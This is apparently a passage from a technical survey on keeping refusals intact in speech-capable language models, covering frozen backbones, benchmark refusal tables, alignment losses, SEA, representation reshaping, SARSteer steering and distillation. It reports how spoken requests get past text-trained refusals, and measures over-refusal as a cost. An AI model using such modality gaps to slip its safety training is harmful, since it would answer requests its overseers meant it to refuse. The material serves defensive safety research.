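The researchers avoided the breakdown by adding LoRA matrices to Llama, which let the backbone change a little, and training on Qwen2.5's replies again. The model then recognised sounds well, but its ability to follow instructions about the form of its reply, such as a length limit, fell 10 percent below that of the text model. With Llama's own replies as targets, LoRA made little difference on most tests. The matrices seem to have served mainly to fit Qwen2.5's way of replying.

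### Inserting a transcript

DeSTA2.5-Audio has another protection besides its frozen weights. If a recording contains speech, Whisper also transcribes it, and the backbone receives the transcript as ordinary text tokens next to the adapter's vectors. With $P$ for the typed prompt, $F$ for the 64 vectors from the adapter and $t$ for the transcript, the backbone reads the sequence

$$[\,P;\ F;\ E(t)\,].$$

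Without $F$ this would be a cascade. The transcript consists of entries from the table $E$, the form in which the backbone learned to refuse harmful requests, so a harmful request still reaches it that way even if it can make little use of the adapter's vectors. However, the system has to wait for the transcript and inherits the cascade's transcription errors. The vectors are meant to supply what the transcript leaves out, such as tone or background sound.

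The two designs refuse harmful requests at nearly the same rate. Lu and colleagues compared DeSTA2.5-Audio with a plain cascade of the same Whisper and Llama models on the 520 AdvBench requests in synthetic speech. The cascade refused 98.08 percent and DeSTA2.5-Audio 98.27 percent, a difference of one request. This comparison can't separate the effect of the frozen weights from that of the transcript.

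Delegation goes further, with the voice model handing the whole task to a separate text model and speaking the result. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), GPT-Live does this with questions that need web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work. OpenAI notes in the system card that the delegated part reflects the safety training of the model that does it. But the voice model still decides what to pass on, and it depends on its own refusals for short harmful questions that need neither a search nor much reasoning.

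### Safety scores with frozen and trained backbones

The widest comparison uses *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for voice assistants. The researchers gave each model the AdvBench requests as text and as synthetic speech and counted replies that contained stock refusal phrases. They scored only the written replies because some of the models cannot speak. The table shows their results beside scores on the same spoken requests for DeSTA2.5-Audio, Freeze-Omni and GLM-4-Voice.

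| Model | Text backbone during speech training | Refused when typed (%) | Refused when spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B | unchanged | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| DiVA | frozen | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | frozen | – | 98.3 |
| Freeze-Omni | frozen | – | 97.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | trained | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| GLM-4-Voice | trained | – | 88.1 |
| Mini-Omni2 | trained | 92.9 | 57.5 |
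| Moshi | trained | no text input | 44.2 |
| Mini-Omni | trained | 86.4 | 37.1 |
| VITA | trained | 95.2 | 26.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | trained | 98.5 | 11.4 |

Held and colleagues built DiVA around a frozen Llama 3. Neither DiVA nor Freeze-Omni passes a transcript to its backbone, so a frozen model can refuse blunt spoken requests without one. Freeze-Omni is the only frozen-backbone model here that also speaks, but its score, like the others, is evidence only of how it handles spoken input.

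LLaMA-Omni is the most useful comparison because it shares a backbone with the cascade. It refused 512 of the 520 requests when they were typed and 59 when they were spoken. It still refused typed requests after speech training, although it scored 51.0 for following typed instructions, against 76.7 for the original Llama model. The most likely explanation is that training on 200,000 spoken instructions with short, helpful answers led the backbone to answer whatever arrived as speech. Stock-phrase scoring counts some harmless replies as failures, so LLaMA-Omni probably gave unsafe answers to fewer than the 89 percent of spoken requests that it was scored as not refusing.

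The models differ in ways other than freezing that could explain much of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. All three with frozen backbones learned from their own backbone's responses to text, while LLaMA-Omni learned from another model's. Mini-Omni and Mini-Omni2 use a backbone of only half a billion parameters. Freezing looks like a dependable way to keep these refusals, but developers can also keep them while training the backbone. Qwen2-Audio refused the same share in both forms, and the much newer Qwen3-Omni did as well as any model in the table, although its developers had unfrozen the whole model.

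AdvBench is also an easy test. DiVA scored about 26 percent on both sets of VoiceBench's spoken multiple-choice questions, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. When the same questions were typed, it scored 63 and 77 percent. DiVA can still refuse 98 percent of AdvBench despite understanding spoken questions so poorly, probably because it needs only the gist of a blunt request to refuse it. It may do much worse on requests whose harm depends on a detail. VoiceBench also has no harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, so it can't be used to measure whether these models over-refuse.

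Feng and colleagues also compared typed AdvBench requests with neutral spoken ones, which came with a typed instruction to respond to the speech. The next table gives their results for the eight open models as the share of text replies without a refusal phrase and the share that GPT-4o judged unsafe.

| Model | No refusal phrase, typed (%) | No refusal phrase, spoken (%) | Unsafe, typed (%) | Unsafe, spoken (%) |
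|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.0 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| SpeechGPT | 8.8 | 34.6 | 19.0 | 17.5 |
| SALMONN-7B | 19.8 | 82.7 | 23.7 | 34.2 |
| SALMONN-13B | 30.4 | 79.6 | 48.5 | 72.9 |
| Typhoon-audio | 56.3 | 84.2 | 45.2 | 64.0 |

DeSTA2.5-Audio's refusals changed least, with 14 replies to typed requests and 15 replies to spoken ones lacking a refusal phrase. One would expect this from a design that gives a transcript to a text model with unchanged weights. Because the backbone is frozen, the typed results are in effect those of Llama 3.1. DeSTA2.5-Audio's unsafe answers fell from 15 typed requests to 2 spoken ones, but only the spoken condition included the extra typed instruction, so the improvement may not come from the speech. Qwen2.5-Omni did slightly better.

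### Tone, timing and style

A text model is trained on writing, so it hasn't learned how sarcasm sounds, when to let a speaker finish, or how long an answer people will listen to when they can't skim it. If its weights stay frozen, it may never learn these things. Developers of frozen models acknowledge part of this problem. Lu and colleagues write that text descriptions cannot capture every acoustic nuance, and they plan to train on audio targets and human preferences. Wang, Li and colleagues list understanding emotion and richer speaking styles as future work.

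The argument for tone is that the backbone has already learned a great deal about sadness and anger from text, so the adapter only has to convey that the speaker is sad. On a set of tests covering emotion and similar qualities, DeSTA2.5-Audio got 63.7 percent right. A cascade with the same backbone, which receives only the words, got 40.5 percent, and Qwen2-Audio got 29.2 percent after training on more than 70 times as much audio. In a smaller version of the experiment, adding LoRA to the backbone did not help with these tests, though it raised accuracy on questions about the speaker from 52.7 to 61.4 percent. On a separate group of phonetics and prosody tasks, DeSTA2.5-Audio did slightly worse than the cascade, which has no access to prosody.

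This matters for safety when the risk lies only in the sound, as in the VoxSafeBench requests that strong models handled well only when the cue was written out. Lu and colleagues try to close this gap by training the adapter to make the backbone reply as if it had read a description of the voice, but some of the gap may remain. They also looked for the layer of the backbone where sound takes on the meaning of the matching words, such as "The speaker is a male", and found almost no match before about layer 22 of 32. If the decision to refuse forms earlier than that, a warning sign in the voice could be recognized too late to affect it. The AdvBench scores don't test this, because the harm in those requests is entirely in the words.

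A model can handle some of the timing of a conversation with its backbone frozen. Wang, Li and colleagues added a small classifier on top of the frozen model's last layer. As the user's speech streams in, the classifier predicts whether to keep listening, start a new reply, or stop listening without replying. This method can't provide Moshi's three parallel streams. A text model hasn't been trained on input of that form, so developers who want it have to train the backbone.

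**Style** is the easiest to change. Lu and colleagues simply instructed DeSTA2.5-Audio to act as a voice assistant and a natural conversation partner, and it came close to the cascade on VoiceBench's open-ended questions. Fang and colleagues went further and trained LLaMA-Omni on short, speakable replies. When GPT-4o rated written replies partly on how well they suited speech, LLaMA-Omni scored 3.99 and Qwen2-Audio 3.47, although LLaMA-Omni's stronger backbone accounts for some of the lead.

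Wang, Li and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the text model is fine-tuned on text written in the desired style. The model is then no longer guaranteed to handle typed requests as it did before, since any fine-tuning can weaken refusals. But a developer can fine-tune before speech training starts, retest the refusals in text, where good tests are plentiful, and only then freeze the weights.

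## Aligning speech and text representations

A frozen backbone refuses a spoken request only if the encoder and adapter turn it into vectors that the backbone handles like the typed version. On one view, refusals fail in speech because harmful spoken requests produce internal activations in a region where the model answers, even though the backbone can still refuse. If that is right, developers don't need to teach refusal again, only to move the activations of harmful spoken requests into the region where the model refuses and leave those of harmless ones where they are.

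### Evidence that requests land in the wrong place

The clearest test of this view comes from models that take images. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four open vision-language models 972 requests from a safety benchmark, each as text alone and as text with an image. Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision refused roughly 80 percent of the harmful requests in text but fewer than half when an image carried part of the content. Two LLaVA models refused less than 5 percent of the image versions.

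To check whether the image versions were simply vaguer, the researchers had two other models compare each pair. Both judged that at least 97 percent of the harmful pairs had the same intent. When the tested models failed to refuse an image request, between 83 and 98 percent of their replies addressed the harmful intent at least in part, so the models had mostly understood what the user wanted.

Zhang and colleagues then used typed requests to find the part of the activations that separates safe from unsafe requests, and the boundary beyond which a model tends to refuse. Harmful typed requests lay beyond this boundary, but most harmful image requests did not. When the researchers pushed the activations of image requests across it, the models refused even harmless ones. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the refusal behaviour learned from text still works when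 an image request's activations cross the boundary. Training the models to place harmful image requests beyond the boundary raised the average refusal rate to 99 percent and reduced general ability by less than 2 percent.

Speech may differ from images, since a spoken request contains the same words as the typed one and the model doesn't have to work out what a picture shows. A later section examines the separate question of whether spoken and typed requests share one refusal direction.

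### The alignment loss

The most direct way to correct a misplaced request is to train the model to represent an utterance and its transcript alike. Suppose the backbone reads a recording and, separately, its transcript. Let $h_s^{(l)}$ and $h_t^{(l)}$ summarise its activations at layer $l$ for the speech and the text. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{l} d\big(h_s^{(l)}, h_t^{(l)}\big),$$

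where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual training objective, $d$ is a distance and $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts. Developers usually treat the transcript's activations as a fixed target. Otherwise training could shrink the distance by changing how the model handles text.

A recording produces several times as many vectors as its transcript, so there is no natural one-to-one comparison. Published methods deal with this in different ways:

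- *SpeechMapper* (2026) works on the vectors that enter the backbone. It trains the adapter to output the transcript's own token vectors followed by padding, which the backbone ignores. The distance is the mean squared error, and errors on words count for more than errors on padding.
- *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026) averages all the activations at one inner layer into a single vector for the utterance and another for the transcript, with $\lambda = 0.1$.
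- *LLM-Codec* (2026) compares only the last activation on each side, which in this kind of model summarises everything before it, across the middle layers (10 to 25 in a 32-layer model).
- *Adaptive Inner Speech-Text Alignment for LLM-based Speech Translation* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of vectors would have to move to become the other.

Rewarding only closeness between speech and text representations can make them collapse, so that different utterances end up with nearly the same vector. *LLM-Codec* therefore adds a contrastive loss that pulls a recording towards its own transcript and away from other recent transcripts.

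Comparing averaged activations can miss differences that matter for refusals. "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" and "How do I get into my own email account?" share almost every word, so their averaged vectors will be close. A loss that compares averages can therefore be low even if the model no longer distinguishes the request it should refuse from the one it should answer. Comparing activations at the last input position probably works better, since the model predicts the first word of its reply from there.

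### What closeness guarantees

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, prove a result that makes the case for alignment precise. Take a set of requests in spoken and typed form, and let $\delta$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of inner representations, a measure of how much they differ. If the reply depends only on those representations, then for any kind of reply $U$,

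$$\big|P_{\text{speech}}(U) - P_{\text{text}}(U)\big| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

Let $U$ be the set of refusals, and suppose a model refuses 98 percent of a set of typed harmful requests. With $\delta = 0.02$ the bound is 0.1, so the model must refuse at least 88 percent of the spoken versions. With $\delta = 2$ the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. But $U$ can also be the set of harmful answers to a jailbreak prompt, so tighter alignment also carries the text model's weaknesses into speech.

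The training losses minimise other quantities instead of this divergence, and those quantities predict behaviour less reliably. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) found that in the deeper layers of speech models, speech and text representations become more similar in direction but less similar in magnitude. A cosine loss compares only directions, so it would miss the growing difference in magnitude. However, the study found that more similar representations correlate with a smaller performance gap between speech and text.

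In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models the same reasoning problems in speech and in text, looking for cases where a model represents the two similarly but processes them differently. Qwen2.5-Omni solved 72.7 percent of the typed problems and 59.9 percent of the spoken ones. Its representations of speech and text were similar in the middle layers, but in the last few layers it separated the right answer from the wrong ones differently for each. When the researchers adjusted the speech activations at the input layer to have the same mean and spread as text, accuracy fell from 62.3 to 46.8 percent.

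Hsu and colleagues' similarity measure compares how the vectors within each set relate to one another, not where the sets lie. Two sets can therefore score high and still be far apart, which could make a model fail to refuse. The researchers also tested answers to problems rather than refusals, and refusals may need less precision. Still, a developer who adds an alignment loss can't assume that a small loss means the model will refuse the same requests in speech as in text.

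Three methods aimed at refusals have published results for speech: SEA, Reshaping Representation Space and SARSteer. Their results only cover how models handle spoken input, even when the models can also produce speech.

### Synthetic embeddings in place of recordings

Training a model to refuse harmful spoken requests takes recordings of such requests, or at least synthetic speech, and good generators don't exist for some kinds of input. *SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for either by generating embeddings directly in the region where the audio encoder maps its input. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests represented by these embeddings and does not move speech representations closer to text.

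The process starts with a harmful written instruction, such as one asking for steps to hire a hacker to breach a competitor's computers. GPT-4o-mini picks out the harmful phrase, "hire a hacker", and replaces it in the instruction with "this activity". The researchers then encode a silent recording and treat the resulting embedding $E$ as the only thing that training may change. With the whole model frozen, they adjust $E$ to minimise

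$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, E\big).$$

Here $x_1$ is a question about what is in the audio, and $y_1$ is a reply saying that it contains the harmful phrase. The pair $x_2, y_2$ does the same for style, for example a woman speaking English in an angry voice. The resulting audio would mean nothing to a human listener, but the model describes it as speech with that content. On Qwen2-Audio, this took about 12 seconds per example on one consumer graphics card and reached the intended content 98 percent of the time. When asked about the audio in new wording, the model still gave the right content 97 percent of the time.

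They then trained Qwen2-Audio on 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples, combining the cleaned instructions with the synthetic embeddings and safe replies. For comparison, they ran the same training on the original text. The table shows the rates of unsafe answers on their own benchmark, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. In the "phrase spoken" tests, a typed instruction refers to an activity or product named only in the audio. The figures average two such tests, one with white noise before the phrase. The last column shows scores, on a ten-point scale, for the speech questions in AIR-Bench, a general test of audio chat.

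| Training | Unsafe, typed (%) | Unsafe, fully spoken (%) | Unsafe, phrase spoken (%) | Speech chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 7.7 | 29.2 | 5.47 |
| Supervised, text only | 5.1 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 5.58 |
| Supervised, SEA | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 4.87 |
| DPO, text only | 6.6 | 4.9 | 27.2 | 5.58 |
| DPO, SEA | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 5.57 |

SEA works very well when the harm is split between speech and text. For fully spoken requests, it has only a small advantage over text-only training, which already cut the unsafe answer rate from 7.7 to under 5 percent. The DPO version of SEA barely improved on that.

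Chat quality dropped only in the supervised version, whose speech score fell from 5.47 to 4.87, with smaller falls for sound, music and mixed audio. Supervised training on text alone caused no such drop, so the synthetic embeddings are probably responsible. Lu, Peng and colleagues recommend the DPO version, which scored 5.57 on speech. They did not report how often the trained models refuse harmless requests, so the table may understate the drawbacks of either version.

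### Moving harmful questions to where the model refuses

The researchers who wrote *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* followed it with a training method that sets an explicit target for every question. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, start from the first word of the reply. After reading a question, a model has a final vector $v$ at its last layer. It scores each possible next token by multiplying $v$ by a row of fixed weights for that token. Refusals by Alibaba's Qwen models typically begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry", while answers begin with words like "The" or "Sure". The score for "I" is

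$$L_{\text{I}} = \sum_{p} w_p v_p,$$

so each component of $v$ makes its own separate contribution to a refusal.

**The safety vector.** The researchers need examples of harmful questions that the model refuses, but the oldest Qwen model refused almost none. They therefore play each harmful question with a typed note telling the model to refuse because the question breaks safety policy. Call the resulting vector $\tilde v(h)$. They also play a harmless version of the question without the note, which gives $v(b)$. The average difference over $N = 700$ pairs is

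$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\tilde v(h_n) - v(b_n)\big).$$

$\Delta$ reflects everything that differs between the two conditions, including the meaning of the questions. To keep mainly what leads to refusal, the researchers rank its components by $w_p\Delta_p$, their effect on the score for "I", and set all but the top share to zero. The result is the safety vector $s$. About 51 percent of the components have a positive effect. The researchers keep all of those for Qwen-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, and the top 25 percent for Qwen2-Audio.

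**Separate targets.** With $v_0$ for the vectors of the original model, the targets are

$$t(h) = v_0(h) + s, \qquad t(b) = v_0(b) - s.$$

Harmful questions move towards refusal and harmless ones move away from it, which is meant to keep the model from refusing the harmless ones too.

**The weight penalty.** Training minimises the distance to the targets plus the size of the change in the weights:

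$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{d}\big\|v_\theta(d) - t(d)\big\|^2 + \|\theta - \theta_0\|^2 .$$

The second term discourages large changes, which could make the model forget other abilities. The researchers train only LoRA matrices on the backbone and leave the speech encoder frozen. The method needs no written replies because the targets are vectors.

### A worked example

Real models have thousands of components, but three are enough to show the method. Let the weights for "I" be $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and those for "The" be $(0, 1, 0.5)$. Suppose that the average difference is $\Delta = (1, 0.5, 0.4)$. The effects on the score for "I" are

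$$2 \times 1 = 2, \qquad -1 \times 0.5 = -0.5, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2.$$

The middle component works against refusal, so the method drops it and the safety vector is $s = (1, 0, 0.4)$.

For a harmful question with $v_0 = (0.2, 1, 0)$, "I" scores $0.4 - 1 + 0 = -0.6$ and "The" scores 1, so the model starts to answer. At the target, $(1.2, 1, 0.4)$, "I" scores $2.4 - 1 + 0.2 = 1.6$ and "The" scores 1.2, so the model starts to refuse. If the method had added all of $\Delta$, the vector would have been $(1.2, 1.5, 0.4)$, "I" would have scored 1.1 and "The" 1.7, and the model would still have answered.

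For a harmless question with $v_0 = (0.3, 1.2, 0.2)$, "The" scores 1.3 and "I" scores −0.5. With the target, $(-0.7, 1.2, -0.2)$, "The" scores 1.1 and "I" scores −2.7. The gap grows from 1.8 to 3.8, so the model becomes less likely to refuse.

The example also shows the method's main limitation. It acts on a single word, "I", which can also begin a compliant answer such as "I can help with that." The models still learned to refuse, not just to say "I". In the tests, the retrained Qwen2.5-Omni began 84 percent of its refusals with "I" and the rest with other words.

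### Training data and four supervised baselines

The 700 harmful questions come from BeaverTails, a collection of written safety examples, with 50 from each of 14 categories. GPT-4-Turbo changed one to three words in each to make a harmless counterpart, so "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" became "How do I teach my dog to befriend cats?" Google's speech synthesis software voiced both. Yang, Qu and colleagues trained three generations of Alibaba's models this way, and compared the method with four kinds of supervised fine-tuning that used the same weight penalty:

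- Full replies: the model learns whole written replies to 1,400 spoken questions from BeaverTails, some harmful and some harmless.
- First word, matched: the model learns only the first word of the reply, on the 700 harmful questions and their 700 counterparts.
- First word, random: the same, but with harmless questions chosen at random instead of the matched ones.
- Late refusal: the model also learns to switch to a refusal after up to ten tokens of a harmful answer.

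The tests used the 350 harmful questions and the harmless questions from the same researchers' earlier study, with five replies to each question. "Mixed" means a spoken question with a typed instruction. Qwen-Audio can't take speech as its only input. The last column gives the study's net safety improvement score, which is the fall in the unsafe answer rate minus the rise in the over-refusal rate, averaged over the types of input.

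| Model and training | Unsafe, mixed (%) | Unsafe, typed (%) | Unsafe, spoken (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen-Audio**, original | 56.65 | 19.49 | – | 1.14 | – |
| Full replies | 24.86 | 36.29 | – | 0.40 | 8.24 |
| First word, matched | 7.60 | 3.77 | – | 7.83 | 25.70 |
| First word, random | 2.11 | 1.77 | – | 18.06 | 19.21 |
| Late refusal | 0.34 | 1.26 | – | 85.49 | −47.08 |
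| Reshaping Representation Space | 7.54 | 0.46 | – | 2.51 | 32.70 |
| **Qwen2-Audio**, original | 28.11 | 10.93 | 6.17 | 1.31 | – |
| Full replies | 19.66 | 36.11 | 19.83 | 0.74 | −9.56 |
| First word, matched | 2.63 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 10.11 | 4.48 |
| First word, random | 1.94 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 16.63 | −1.53 |
| Late refusal | 2.51 | 1.31 | 1.43 | 16.69 | −2.06 |
| Reshaping Representation Space | 5.94 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 2.06 | 10.61 |
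| **Qwen2.5-Omni**, original | 10.0 | 13.09 | 8.63 | 1.66 | – |
| Full replies | 34.0 | 24.0 | 12.74 | 0.29 | −11.64 |
| First word, matched | 2.23 | 2.57 | 1.54 | 6.17 | 3.95 |
| First word, random | 0.80 | 1.66 | 1.09 | 8.00 | 3.05 |
| Late refusal | 1.94 | 2.97 | 2.46 | 34.23 | −24.45 |
| Reshaping Representation Space | 2.06 | 2.69 | 1.66 | 2.17 | 7.93 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on full replies was meant to make the models safer, but it raised Qwen2.5-Omni's unsafe answer rate on mixed prompts from 10.0 to 34.0 percent and made all three models less safe on typed requests. Over-refusal also fell, so the models had become more willing to answer harmful and harmless requests alike. Many of the 1,400 training examples were ordinary helpful replies, which probably outweighed the refusals.

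Reshaping Representation Space lowered the unsafe answer rate in every condition. On Qwen2.5-Omni with mixed prompts, the rate fell from 10.0 to 2.06 percent, while over-refusal rose from 1.66 to 2.17 percent. Across the three models, over-refusal rose by an average of 0.88 percentage points. The unsafe answer rate also fell on typed requests, although every training example contained a spoken question.

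The first-word baselines were sometimes safer. On Qwen2-Audio, matched first-word training cut the rate for fully spoken questions to 1.31 percent, against 2.40 for the new method, but the model refused 10 percent of harmless questions instead of 2. Replacing the matched, near-identical harmless questions with random ones raised over-refusal by 1.8 to 10.2 percentage points, presumably because the models learned to refuse based on alarming words.

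### Reading the net score

On fully spoken questions, Qwen2.5-Omni's unsafe answer rate fell by 6.97 points and its over-refusal rate rose by 0.51, for a net improvement of 6.46 points. The average net improvement across all three input types was 7.93 points.

The score is useful for ranking methods on one model, but not for comparing models. Qwen-Audio scores 32.70 mostly because it was so unsafe to begin with. The score also gives equal weight to a point of over-refusal and a point of unsafe answers. Most people who talk to an assistant ask for nothing harmful, so a point of over-refusal affects many more conversations, but a harmful answer can do far more damage than an unnecessary refusal. Developers who weigh these differently could reasonably prefer first-word training on Qwen2-Audio, even though its score is less than half as high.

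### Side effects and limits

AIR-Bench chat scores barely changed for Qwen2-Audio (6.86 to 6.83) and Qwen2.5-Omni (5.59 to 5.53), but Qwen-Audio's fell from 6.03 to 5.43. Speech recognition improved slightly in the two newer models and got worse in Qwen-Audio, whose word error rate rose from 9.0 to 10.7 percent. Some translation scores rose slightly and others fell slightly.

The weight penalty matters more for some models than for others. Without it, over-refusal on Qwen2-Audio rose from 2.06 to 9.14 percent, and Qwen-Audio's chat score dropped to 4.66. Keeping more components improves safety but reduces helpfulness. On Qwen2-Audio, raising the share kept from 12.5 to 51 percent lowered the unsafe answer rate on mixed prompts from 8.40 to 5.71 percent but raised over-refusal from 1.37 to 3.89 percent. Yang, Qu and colleagues chose each model's setting using the same test questions on which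 they report results, so the published figures are probably slightly too favorable.

The researchers also turned the typed prompts into speech and trained Qwen2.5-Omni on audio alone. Its unsafe answer rate on fully spoken questions fell from 8.63 to 1.60 percent, while over-refusal rose from 1.49 to 2.17 percent and its VoiceBench score fell from 73.42 to 72.24. This result is the most relevant to voice assistants, although the model still replied in text. The researchers tested only plain harmful questions, not jailbreaks, and only Qwen models. The method depends on these models starting their refusals with "I", and another model's refusals might begin with several different words.

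### Adding a refusal vector as the model replies

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while the model writes its reply, without changing its weights. This technique is called steering.

The obvious way to find such a vector is to compare activations for harmful and harmless spoken questions. When Lin and colleagues tried this, the unsafe answer rate of Qwen2-Audio rose from 51.6 to 84.0 percent, and they conclude that audio activations are a poor basis for steering. The increase is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because their vector pointed from harmful questions towards harmless ones, which a model answers. Researchers who steer text models towards refusal usually push the other way. Lin and colleagues also tried a vector that pointed from harmful questions the model had answered to ones it had refused. This was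 a fairer test, and the unsafe answer rate was even higher, at 90.8 percent.

The researchers therefore took the vector from text. They played 100 harmful questions with a typed instruction, once as it was and once with the sentence "I cannot assist with that" added. At each layer, the difference between the two average activations is the refusal vector:

$$\hat v = \mu_{\text{with refusal text}} - \mu_{\text{without}}.$$

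Adding $\hat v$ makes the model refuse more, including when it shouldn't. To limit this, the researchers collected activations for 100 harmless questions and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept the top ten directions as the columns of a matrix $U$ and removed the part of the refusal vector that lies along them:

$$\hat v_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,\hat v, \qquad h' = h + 0.1\,\hat v_\perp .$$

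If the refusal vector were $(1, 2, 0.5)$ and harmless questions varied mainly along the second component, the model would add a tenth of $(1, 0, 0.5)$.

The model adds the same vector to every request, harmful or not. This avoids extra refusals of harmless requests only if their chance of refusal depends mostly on the directions that the method removed. Lin and colleagues assume this in their mathematical argument, and it seems to be partly true. When they measured how strongly requests aligned with the vector, harmful and harmless ones differed by about half a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap considerably. Steering could also affect the voice in designs such as Freeze-Omni, where the speech decoder takes the backbone's internal states as input. Lin and colleagues left the decoder out of their analysis.

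The next table gives results for six models on 250 harmful spoken questions with a typed instruction, and a harmless counterpart for each. The balanced refusal rate averages the percentage of harmful questions refused and the percentage of harmless ones not refused, so a model that refuses everything scores 50.

| Model | Unsafe, original (%) | Unsafe, SARSteer (%) | Balanced rate, original | Balanced rate, SARSteer |
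|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 10.8 | 70.2 | 80.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 10.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 |
| MiDashengLM | 12.8 | 0.0 | 57.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 31.2 | 71.8 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 5.2 | 95.3 | 94.0 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0 | 30.0 | 71.4 | 69.2 |

The large gain on Qwen2-Audio didn't carry over to every model. Voxtral-Mini still gave unsafe answers to 30 percent of harmful questions. MiDashengLM stopped giving unsafe answers, but its balanced rate of 53.2 means it refused harmful questions only 6.4 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Qwen3-Omni was already good and changed little.

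Steering compares well with the simpler method of adding a written warning to the prompt. One such warning, AdaShield, cut Voxtral-Mini's unsafe answer rate to 2.4 percent, but it made all three of the newer models tested (the two Omni models and Voxtral-Mini) refuse more than half of the harmless questions. With SARSteer, none of the three refused more than 1.6 percent. SARSteer also had little effect on general chat quality on AIR-Bench, where Qwen2-Audio's score went from 7.43 to 7.53 and Kimi-Audio's from 7.20 to 7.10. It gave some protection against disguised requests too. On 50 harmful questions reworded by an attack program and then converted to speech by software, it cut Kimi-Audio's unsafe answer rate from 58 to 10 percent.

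These unsafe answer rates aren't comparable with those for Reshaping Representation Space. Lin and colleagues built their test from the same set of 350 questions, but they scored the original Qwen2.5-Omni at 42.0 percent unsafe on mixed prompts, compared with 10.0 percent in the other study. The two studies used different synthetic voices and judged the answers differently. People who checked 500 of the judge model's decisions without seeing its labels disagreed with 46. In 43 of those, the judge had marked a harmless reply as unsafe, typically a refusal followed by advice on staying safe.

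Lin and colleagues also retrained Qwen2-Audio with Reshaping Representation Space on their own 100 pairs of questions. The training had no useful effect, leaving the unsafe answer rate at 52.4 percent. The method's developers designed it for 700 pairs, so the comparison mainly shows that SARSteer needs fewer examples. SARSteer's results hardly changed when the researchers cut the number from 100 to 10. Reshaping Representation Space, trained on all 700 pairs, reduced Qwen2.5-Omni's unsafe answers on mixed prompts by about four fifths, while SARSteer reduced them by about a quarter. The stricter judge may account for some of that difference, but a developer who can make the recordings and retrain the model will probably get more from training than from steering.

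## Distilling text refusals into spoken replies

Steering and representation training act on a model's internal activations and rely on the right reply to follow, whereas distillation trains the model on the reply itself. For almost any spoken request, a developer can take the answer the text backbone would write after reading the transcript and train the speech model to give that answer when it receives the recording. If the backbone refuses the typed question about the neighbour's email account, the same refusal becomes the training target for the spoken question.

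The best argument for distillation is that it copies the text model's helpful answers to borderline requests along with its refusals. Developers have usually put far more safety work into the text model than anyone will put into its spoken counterpart, and part of that work taught the text model to help with harmless requests that sound alarming. A developer who collects new spoken examples instead has to decide again which requests to refuse, with much less data.

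### The distillation loss

Let $a$ be a recording and $x$ its transcript. The teacher is the backbone reading $x$, and the student is the speech model receiving $a$. At each position $t$ of the reply, both give a probability to every possible next token $v$. Training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid a, y_{<t})}.$$

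Suppose that only two first words are possible, "Sorry" and "Sure". After reading a harmful request, the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1. The student, given the recording, gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.4} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx 0.73 - 0.18 = 0.55.$$

If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04. It reaches zero at 0.9 and 0.1, so the student also learns the teacher's remaining uncertainty. Hard distillation takes less compute. The teacher writes a reply and the student trains on that text as an ordinary example, which discards the teacher's other probabilities.

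The loss trains the student to copy the teacher's mistakes too. If the teacher gave "Sorry" a probability of only 0.3, training would lower the student's probability from 0.4 and make the student less safe. The teacher also never receives the audio, so in the light bulb example the loss is lowest when the speech model gives the child the same instructions it would give an adult. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem in DeSTA2.5-Audio by giving the teacher a written description of the voice as well as the words.

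### The Distilled Voice Assistant

Held and colleagues built their Distilled Voice Assistant (DiVA) without annotated replies. Speech models usually learn to follow instructions from spoken requests paired with written answers, and few such datasets exist. DiVA needed only recordings with transcripts, which speech recognition researchers have collected for years. Held and colleagues used the English part of Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud on their own devices. Llama 3 8B Instruct produced the training target from each transcript.

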